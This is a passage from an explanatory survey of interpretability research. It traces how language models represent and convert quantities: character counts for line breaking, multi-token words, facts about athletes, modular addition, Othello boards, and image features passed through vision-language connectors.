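The model also needs the line width to calculate how much room is left. Each newline token encodes the length of the line it ends, in the same kind of curved format. Researchers do not yet know how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest, or an average weighted toward recent lines.

Attention can compare the character count with the line width because the current token's query contains the count and the newline's key contains the width. The dot product of the two vectors sets the attention score. In the residual stream, the two curves point in mostly different directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between the probe vectors for counts and those for widths never exceeded about 0.25. Heads that they call boundary heads multiply the vectors by matrices that align the curves almost exactly, with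 a maximum cosine of about 1. For a random head in the same layer, the cosines showed almost no pattern. The boundary heads also shift one curve along the other, so that a count matches a slightly larger width.

A simplified version puts both numbers on a circle with a period of 150, so that count c has the vector (cos(2πc/150), sin(2πc/150)) and width w has the vector with w in place of c. Rotating the count's vector by 12 degrees moves it forward by 5 characters. A head can do this with a fixed 2 × 2 matrix, which works for every count. The dot product of the rotated count and the width is then

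score = cos(2π(w − c − 5)/150)

The score is highest when exactly 5 characters remain. If w = 50, it is about 0.99 at c = 42 and 0.5 at c = 20. The same head works for any width without learning anything new, so with w = 100 it gives 0.99 at c = 92. Attention then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. This can turn a moderate gap in score into a large gap in attention, and it suppresses the weak false matches that the ripples cause.

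This would not work with the thermometer format. A linear map can only stretch or shift a number stored along a single direction, so the score would be roughly the product of c and w, which keeps rising as the line of text gets longer and has no peak near the end.

One rotation is still not enough, as the table shows for a width of 50 and two heads with different offsets.

| Count c | Characters remaining | Score, offset 5 | Score, offset 15 |
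|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 42 | 8 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 45 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 48 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The head with an offset of 5 gives the same score with 8 characters remaining as with 2, and the difference decides whether many words fit. The other head gives these two cases different scores, so the two heads together can distinguish them. An open curve also avoids a problem with the circle, where counts near 0 lie next to widths near 150, so the model would predict the end of a 150-character line at its beginning.

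Haiku also solves this problem by combining several heads. One boundary head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, but the boundary heads come in groups of about three with different offsets, and each one's output changes most over a different range. Their summed outputs trace a new curve for the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that others must exist to give the output its curvature, and then found them.

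They tested the new curve as they had tested the count. Removing its two dimensions mainly made the model worse at predicting newlines, and replacing the value on the aluminum prompt changed how likely the model was to end the line.

### Comparing the space left with the next word

About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining (r) and the length of the next token (n) lie in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, and both curves are now almost straight. This makes the final comparison simple, because on a graph with r on one axis and n on the other, the diagonal line n = r separates the cases where the token fits from those where it does not. If the model added both numbers along the same direction, it could not distinguish r = 8 and n = 10, where the line should end, from r = 10 and n = 8, where it should continue, since both add up to 18.

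Gurnee and colleagues found the boundary using averaged activations, then applied it to individual tokens in real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random place where the line should end gets a higher score than a random place where it should not. Some errors come from the model, which may expect the wrong next word, and others come from reducing the problem to three dimensions.

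The dictionary features show a similar step. Some late features are active only if the likely next word is too long for the line, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word only just fits, and they lower that probability. On the aluminum prompt, a "too long" feature had the most influence on the output. Its two largest inputs were a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

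This part of the explanation is less complete than the rest. It treats the next word as a single token, although long words often take several. Haiku also does not seem to use the more general solution, which would be to give the newline the probability of every word too long to fit. Its predictions at the end of a line differ a lot from its predictions for the same text without line breaks.

### Character sequences that disrupt the count

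If the explanation is right, drawing the counting heads' attention away from the newline should disrupt the count. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks the start of a section, and the model may need to count a line's text from that mark. In these files, some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline attend to "@@".

Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of its lines. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most pairs only moderately lowered the probability of a newline, originally 0.79, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs lowered it a lot, and most of those were related to code or delimiters. Pairs that drew more attention away from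 the newline tended to lower the probability more.

They call these sequences "visual illusions", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. The effect also appeared when they asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. The experiment has an advantage over the earlier interventions as evidence because it changes only the text, so nobody has to assume that the model could have produced an artificial activation itself.

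### Why the first probes failed

Gurnee and colleagues report that they first used only probes and activation patching, to test whether they needed the dictionary, and made little progress. They trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current token's position and the line's width, because they did not know that they had to separate the count from the width. They also did not expect the width to be present only at newline tokens, and their first probes assumed a single direction.

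The dictionary features gave the researchers better candidates but broke each curve into many pieces. The features were also confusing at first. Dozens of them seemed vaguely connected to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known line widths. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a piece of information, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable, token or kind of probe.

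A successful probe for the count would not show that the model can use the count for every task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that when later Claude models wrapped lines, the count was missing from the representations behind their verbal reports, but it appeared there when the models were asked for it.

### What open models do

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers cannot check the study directly. In 2026, several groups looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights, and each covered a different part of it.

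Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12–20% of the newlines, while Gemma 2 models predicted 71–78%. Size was not the main factor, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. They attribute this difference to training data. They then trained a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

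| Model | Layer with the best probe | R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The shape matched in the stronger models, where the average activations form a smooth curve, ordered by count, that looks like a helix. Llama and Gemma 2 also have dictionary features that each respond to a limited range of counts, and the directions of these features reproduce most of the curve.

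In the models Sinii and Balagansky studied, the best layer for reading the count was never one of the first two, whereas Haiku's count was already accurate after layer 1. Their probes were also less accurate than Haiku's, and three components captured about as much of the variance as Haiku's six. These differences may come partly from the data, since Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used 28. The single width is probably also why the helix makes about one turn in 155 characters in the stronger models, because a smooth sequence of any length tends to produce waves that fit that length. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the activations or look for heads that rotate one curve onto another.

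Gemma 3 4B has a surprisingly low probe score, given that models in its family predicted 64–75% of the newlines. A model may therefore use the count well even where a linear probe reads it poorly. Without interventions, researchers also can't tell which layer the output depends on, so they might pick the wrong layer if they choose it by probe score.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) tested whether the shape matters by training it directly. The researchers adjusted a small set of weights in Llama 3.1 8B to move its count vectors closer to an ideal helix, without giving the model any feedback on its predictions. This reduced the average error in its line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct line breaks reduced the error to 4.6, but the two methods were about equally good once the prompt contained five or more earlier lines.

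This supports the idea that Llama uses the curve, but the sharper curve alone does not explain the improvement, because copying it into the original model did not reproduce the gains. In a related task, adding months to dates, copying the sharpened geometry raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, while the trained model reached 73.3%. The training must have changed something else that the rest of the network needs.

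Two other projects examined how attention heads transform such curves on different tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, two of whom had worked on the original study, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Activation patching showed that layer 18 was the last layer where the model used the target length from the prompt. Three heads in that layer read the target length, and their combined output grew as the sentence approached it. Like the boundary heads, each was most active over a different range.

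The model also inferred unstated lengths. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would have the same length. Replacing the activations at the end of the first two strings with those from shorter strings made the model predict a shorter third string. The vectors for the target length and the current position lay on two similar curves. In two of the three heads, each position vector was most similar to the vector for the same length, while the third head was skewed towards longer lengths. The similarities also had the ripples found in Haiku.

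Vectors based on the heads' outputs picked out the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells in ordinary text. This suggests that one mechanism serves many tasks, the kind of reuse that redescription requires. But the evidence for these wider uses comes from reading activations. Nobody has changed the heads' output for a tweet or a table cell and shown that the prediction changes.

The pattern is not universal. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B for other ordered quantities, such as bracket nesting depth, code indentation and the size of numbers. Indentation needed two or three components, while the size of numbers needed four or five and formed no orderly curve. Bracket depth fitted into one component, which Bassi and Tomar count as a match with Haiku, but the resemblance is loose.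 In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 had its own direction, depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and a probe for depth was right only 53–57% of the time on new tokens.

Some of Qwen's heads strongly rearranged the indentation vectors while keeping them in order, much as Haiku's boundary heads do with the count. Gemma's heads changed the vectors far less, although linear probes could read indentation equally well in both models. Altering the top three directions made the probes much less accurate in every case. Bassi and Tomar did not measure how this change affected the models' own predictions.

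## Other conversions traced between layers

The line-breaking study followed one quantity through one model. Three older lines of research traced how networks turn pieces of words into words with facts attached, numbers into angles in order to add them, and lists of game moves into a record of the board. The main results date from 2022 to 2024, and later work has confirmed some of them and revised others.

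### From word pieces to words

Tokenisers split text according to how often strings of characters occur, so the pieces of a word often mean nothing by themselves. Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so "astern" is the first position where all four pieces are available. Researchers call the step that joins them detokenisation.

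In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with the input embeddings of the whole vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest embedding was the original word's more than 80% of the time. When a typo had caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

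Words that are always split into several tokens have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last token and inserted it in place of the word in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat it. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For about 23% of the words, the model failed whichever layer the vector came from.

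The vector is therefore in a format that another part of the network can use. But the model did not move it there itself, so this is weaker than the outside use that redescription requires. Kaplan and colleagues put the finding to practical use by adding such words to the vocabulary. They derived the vectors from the model's middle layers and briefly trained two extra matrices. Texts then took 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens, and accuracy at predicting the next token on Wikipedia text hardly changed (51.9% against 52.2%).

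Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the source of the word vector. In words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", they deleted the few MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random MLP outputs had almost no effect. The deletions also made the model worse at naming the capitals of countries whose names had been artificially split. Its accuracy was 88% with no deletions, 74% after random deletions and 41% after targeted ones. The researchers concluded that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an internal lexicon.

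In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours at every layer of two Llama models. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers at the last token of a word or name, but not at other tokens. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon fail to identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars".

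"Erasure" is a misleading name for this, because the vector still determines every piece, as implied by Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts almost surely give different vectors. A linear probe can no longer recover the spelling, but it can now recover the word. Erasure is also an unreliable way to find which words a model knows. When Feucht and colleagues searched Wikipedia articles for sequences with strong erasure, 44.9% of the sequences found in Llama 2 7B were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% in Llama 3 8B. In both models the search missed nearly all such words and names in the articles.

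### How attention and the MLP divide the work

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) placed the start of the process much earlier and questioned the lexicon. It used the fact that some ways of splitting a word work better than others. When Llama 2 7B receives "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", it predicts nearly the same next words as it does for the unsplit word. When it receives "advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft", as though the "d" began a new word.

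Busigin and Pinter measured success by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vectors for the split and unsplit word. They then paired words that share a last piece, such as "po" + "or", which scored 0.91, and "err" + "or", which scored 0.48. Since the last piece is the same, any difference at "or" must have arrived through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53% of the distance to a well-reconstructed "poor". In ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same swap closed 6%.

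Other pairs share their first piece, as "folder" and "food" do when both begin with "fo". For these pairs, swapping the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while swapping the output of layer 1's MLP closed 53%. Attention therefore delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already in place. Gradually turning up the MLP's output from zero improved the word smoothly, from 0.78 to 0.95. Busigin and Pinter take this as evidence against the retrieval of a stored entry, because retrieval would be expected to either happen or not happen.

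Both studies used Llama 2 7B, but one found that the word appears at around layer 15 and the other that the decisive step happens at layer 1, because they measured different things. Copying the whole vector after layer 2 already closes 80% of the gap, so the remaining layers can build the word from it. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison succeeds only once the vector resembles the word's input embedding. The word is therefore in a format that the network's later layers can use well before it is in the format that their comparison detects.

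Busigin and Pinter found the division of work between attention and MLPs in all twelve models they tested. Models that encode token positions by rotating the query and key vectors needed one to five layers, and models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. The method requires a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it cannot test rare names and technical terms, where a failure to join the pieces probably matters most.

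### Looking up a fact

Once a name is complete, the network can attach facts to it. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct answer is "Apple". They blocked the last position from attending to selected earlier positions over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. So information about what is being asked reaches the last position first, and information about the subject follows in later layers.

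By then the vector at the subject's last token carries much more than the name. Geva and colleagues read it with the logit lens and found that, in the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Joe Montana, the American football player, GPT-J's tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

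Attention then selects one of these facts. In 68% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the answer as its top token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent fact. Part of the knowledge is also stored in the attention heads' weights. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly mapped a token of the subject to the answer. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, but the blocking experiments do not depend on it.

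A team at Google DeepMind studied one kind of fact in more detail, the sport that an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, predicted with more than 50% probability. The network has to combine both halves of a name like Joe Montana to identify the sport, since there are many Joes and Montana is also a state.

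Layers 0 and 1 bring the first name to the position of the surname and put each name in its own subspace. For two-token names, the result is close to the sum of one vector for "Joe" as a first name and one for "Montana" as a surname. A linear probe can recover both names from this vector but does poorly at identifying the sport. The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 then convert the vector, and by layer 6 a linear probe classifies the sport with about 90% accuracy. Later, attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The most important of these heads, in layer 16, does this so directly that replacing everything from that layer onwards with a linear probe computed from the head's weights lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

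They also disabled attention from layer 2 onwards, and accuracy fell only slightly. This makes the lookup a clear example of a change of format. Without attention, layers 2 to 6 receive only the vector at one position, so by the data processing inequality they cannot add information about the prompt. A reader who had memorised every athlete's career could already name Joe Montana's sport from the vector after layer 1. The weights of the five MLP layers contain those memorised facts, and the layers use them to turn a pair of names into a form a linear reader can use. How they do this remains unclear, as the team tried to reverse-engineer the layers and by its own account mostly failed.

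The lookup happens even without a question about sport. When the prompt contained only a name, a probe could still read the sport from the early layers with little loss of accuracy. A conversion that runs before any question and loads many facts at once makes those facts available to any attention head that uses them. This is close to the general availability Karmiloff-Smith had in mind, although the team tested only one use, naming the sport.

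Later work complicates this account. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that a name must pass through before the model can answer. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's vector through a few chosen layers and gave the layers in between the activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it had not needed the skipped layers. In the paper's illustration, the vector can skip from the embedding to layer 4 and from there to layer 8.

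For most facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the smallest set contained several layers, not all adjacent. Most facts also had a longer alternative route through deeper layers, which the model does not use in a normal run. Because this other route can take over, the model may normally use a layer to produce an answer even if disabling that layer leaves the answer intact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit only needs to change one necessary step, which would also explain why engineers can successfully edit a fact in a layer that other methods do not identify as its location.

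The type of component most involved in factual recall also varies between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs are key in GPT-style models, but Qwen models concentrate factual associations more in attention. The general order of events that Geva and colleagues describe is better supported than their assignment of storage to particular layers.

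### Addition by rotation

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on such sums and worked out the whole algorithm the networks learned. The best-known network has one layer and adds modulo 113.

The network treats each number as an angle. For a modulus p and a whole-number frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Attention and the MLP then compute products of these, which give the angle of the sum:

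cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

which is highest when c equals a + b modulo p. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is linear and the unembedding can do it.

For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. So 9 becomes 270 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 becomes 150 degrees, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The products give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2.

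The score for c = 2 is 1, but the score for c = 3 is 0.87, which is a narrow margin. With 113 numbers the margin would be far narrower, since a neighbour of the correct answer would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. The table shows how adding the frequency k = 5 changes the scores on the 12-hour clock.

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Sum |
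|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Each frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one, but these wrong answers mostly differ from one frequency to another. With the frequencies combined, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores half as much as the right one.

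The products are the essential conversion. If every pair is equally likely, a linear reader given separate encodings of a and b gets no usable information about their sum mod p, whatever the encodings. The same is true of XOR, which is this problem with p = 2. Once the network has computed cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), a linear reader can find the answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked the algorithm against the network's weights and activations, and by deleting individual frequencies. They also followed its development through training. Networks on this task show "grokking", in which they learn the training sums perfectly, fail on all others for a long time, and then rather suddenly get those right too. Internally, the network first memorised the sums, then gradually formed the rotation circuit, and finally the memorised answers faded. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the finding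 that the circuit's components arose before the sharp improvement on new sums, while interference from the memorised solution still hid their effect. The network was already getting every training sum right when it changed how it computed them, which is the kind of separation between behaviour and representation that interested Karmiloff-Smith.

Networks also find solutions other than rotation. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the analysis to other mathematical groups, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work and notes that changing the training settings can produce qualitatively different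 mechanisms. One-layer transformers used three to eight frequencies, while simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many as there were numbers.

A network trained only on clock arithmetic might be a poor guide to addition in a language model, which learns many other skills. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that these models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 along a helix, which combines a linear component that grows with the number and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 58, the models can use the circle of period 10 to get the last digit, 4, from 6 + 8, and the components that change more slowly to get the size of the answer.

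Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads bring the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLPs turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that into an answer, though they could not isolate exactly how the MLPs combine the two helices. Patching in activations from a fitted helix restored the correct answer nearly as well as patching in the original activations, so the models do use this shape. The similarity to the small networks is therefore well established for the format of the numbers but more tentative for the multiplication step.

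### An Othello board in two formats

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. It was never given a board or the rules, but after it was trained on 20 million random games, only about 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal.

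Knowing where the discs are helps in predicting legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of the squares at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of nonlinear probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so the probe was not simply working out the board itself. They concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear format.

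They also adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc changed, let the network continue, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the average number of wrong moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The intervention worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach.

The conclusion about format was wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes reach 99% accuracy with the labels "mine" (the player to move) and "yours". This format suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both colours.

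The linear black-or-white probe fails because of the XOR problem again. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so its colour depends on whether two yes-or-no facts agree. A single linear probe used on all turns cannot combine them to get the colour. It still does better than guessing, partly because recognising empty squares doesn't require combining the two facts. The nonlinear probe could combine them in its hidden layer, so part of the computation that Li and colleagues attributed to the network's format was happening in the probe.

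Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg intervened more simply, by pushing the activation along the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction. The network's predicted moves then matched the altered board about as well as they had after Li and colleagues' procedure. Both sets of interventions are good evidence that the network uses its record of the board. But Li and colleagues had the format wrong and their interventions still worked, so a successful intervention does not by itself confirm the description it was based on.

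### Paths that straighten with context

These studies all began with a known variable, such as a sport or a sum. Other researchers measure the general shape of a network's representations and how it changes with depth and context.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, treated the vectors at successive tokens as points on a path through activation space. At each token they measured the angle between the step into that point and the step out of it, so 0 degrees means the path continues straight. If successive vectors were unrelated, the angle would average about 120 degrees, because each step moves away from the point that the previous step moved toward. A straighter path might make the next vector easier to predict by extending the line. They measured straightening as the average angle at the first layer minus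 the average angle at a later one.

In Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, the path of the representations from token to token in ordinary text became straighter up to the middle layers (15 to 25) and less straight again towards the end, perhaps because the last layers have to produce particular words. Shuffling the tokens greatly reduced the straightening.

They then tested whether straightening grows as the model learns something from its prompt. They placed 36 common words at random on a six-by-six grid and gave the model the sequence of words visited on a random walk across it. With up to 1,024 words of context, the model learned to give higher scores to neighbouring words on the grid. Its paths through new five-word walks also became straighter in the middle layers, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. Straightness and the neighbours' scores had a correlation of 0.99,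 but over only five context lengths.

In a harder version, the researchers hid the grid by having each of its 16 places show one of four related words at random, and they left out some word pairs altogether. The model still predicted the missing transitions, with straighter paths than at the start of the prompt, so it had learned more than which words follow each other.

Tasks with separate examples gave a different result. In prompts that listed countries and their capitals, the path through the fixed formatting between question and answer became steadily straighter, but the path through the answers did not, even though Hosseini and colleagues included only prompts that the model answered correctly. In a set of riddles, eight examples made the path through the answers less straight. Straightening therefore seems to accompany the prediction of continuous sequences, and it is a poor general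 sign that a model has learned something. Hosseini and colleagues did not alter the geometry directly, so it is unclear whether a straighter path improves the predictions or only comes with better ones.

### How context moves a concept

A word's vector changes with the sentence it appears in. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these changes for about 1,000 English words. They put each word into a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and into five others that emphasised, for example, its category, a typical situation or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is its vector in one of the five prompts minus its vector in the neutral one.

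The displacements for a given prompt pointed in different directions, so context did not simply add the same thing, such as "think about feelings", to every concept. The most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of their variance. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words tended to depart less from the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest, but they held at three depths in all four models for which the paper lists them.

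Different models moved concepts in related ways. To predict how a word would move in Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues found which other words moved similarly in Qwen2.5 7B and averaged those words' movements in Llama. The predictions were clearly better than chance, and the advantage vanished when they shuffled the Qwen similarities. The two models' coordinates are unrelated, so the similarity between the models lies in how the movements relate to one another.

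Among models with published scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, those with higher scores moved concepts in ways more similar to those of Qwen2.5 32B, the highest scorer (a correlation of 0.78). This similarity correlated less strongly with the number of parameters (0.31, not statistically significant). Better models often have better training data, so these results do not establish that capability itself causes the similarity.

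These results complicate the idea that a feature is a fixed direction. Steering adds the same vector regardless of the word, and Hu and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that discards the part of the movement specific to each concept. A linear probe trained on a concept in one kind of sentence may likewise work less well in another, because the context has moved the vector in a direction absent from the probe's training data.

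## What changes when a representation passes between modules

In the conversions described so far, the layers were trained together, so each could adapt to the layers that used its output. Engineers also build systems from separately trained parts, and the receiving part then has to use a format it was not trained on. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are the most common example.

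### The connector

An image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector for each one. The language model needs vectors of a different length, in a format that its own layers can read. A smaller network called the connector converts one into the other. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, describe the whole system with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

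output = LM(CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ))

Here x is the image, ψ the encoder, σ the text of the question and φ the table of token embeddings. The language model LM receives the converted patches and the text as one sequence. In the open model LLaVA, the connector is a two-layer MLP that treats each patch vector v separately:

p = W₂ g(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The function g is nonlinear. The connector turns 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

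This map can move a visual feature onto a direction that the language model already uses, but by the data processing inequality it cannot restore a detail that the encoder dropped. LLaVA's connector cannot combine patches, because it processes each one separately, and it cannot adapt to the question, because σ is not an input to CONN. It therefore has to convert in advance anything a question might need. Some other connectors combine patches but also compress them. Idefics2 reduces 576 vectors to 64, and Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one.

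Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the connector. About half of the neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, but only about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL. They then used the vectors from before and after the connector to search for photos of the same bird species. The share of searches with a match in the first five results fell from 21.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. It rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, although its connector had changed the neighbours most. The connector cannot have added information about the species, so it must have put that information into a format that suits a search by distance. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen's encoder kept training with the rest of the system, while LLaVA's stayed frozen.

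Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. LLaVA answered questions less accurately when the reconstruction was poor in the part of the image that contained the answer. But they acknowledge that a poor reconstruction can also result from the limits of the reconstructing network. When they tried two designs on LLaVA's vectors, a simple MLP had an error of 0.050 and a larger transformer had an error of 0.237. They had used transformers for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL, so the high errors for those models are weak evidence that their connectors destroy information.

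### What the encoder shows and the whole model misses

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with their own image encoders on six tasks that need no outside knowledge. Three tasks involved matching a marked point in one image to one of four points in another. The match could be the same part of a similar object, a part with the same function, or the same spot in a scene under different light or from another angle. The other three involved judging which of two objects was closer to the camera, which of two pictures shared the style of a third, and which image showed a different object from the rest.

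The researchers read answers from the encoder mostly by comparing vectors. For the matching tasks, they chose the point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to the marked point's. Only the depth task needed a trained reader. They then asked the whole model the same questions, and asked them again with a blank image. The table shows accuracy with the DINOv2 encoder.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
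|---|---|---|---|
| Same object part | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Same spot in a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Closer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Three other encoders showed the same pattern, as did three widely used models whose makers had also trained the encoder for use with the language model. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks but never produced the best whole model. Ranking whole models is therefore a poor way to tell which encoder performs best on its own.

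The comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers chose which patches to compare and how, while the whole model had to work this out from the question. It does show that the information was there in a simple format. To find out why the model failed to use it, Fu and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **The information gets lost on the way.** They applied the same direct readout after the connector and after each layer of the language model. Accuracy held up almost throughout, with sharp falls in the last layer on some tasks.
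- **The prompt is unclear.** They added up to ten trainable vectors before the question and trained them on 1,000 examples. This helped only slightly.
- **One part of the system is at fault.** They fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of adjustable weights each time. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks, and it increased attention to the marked points.

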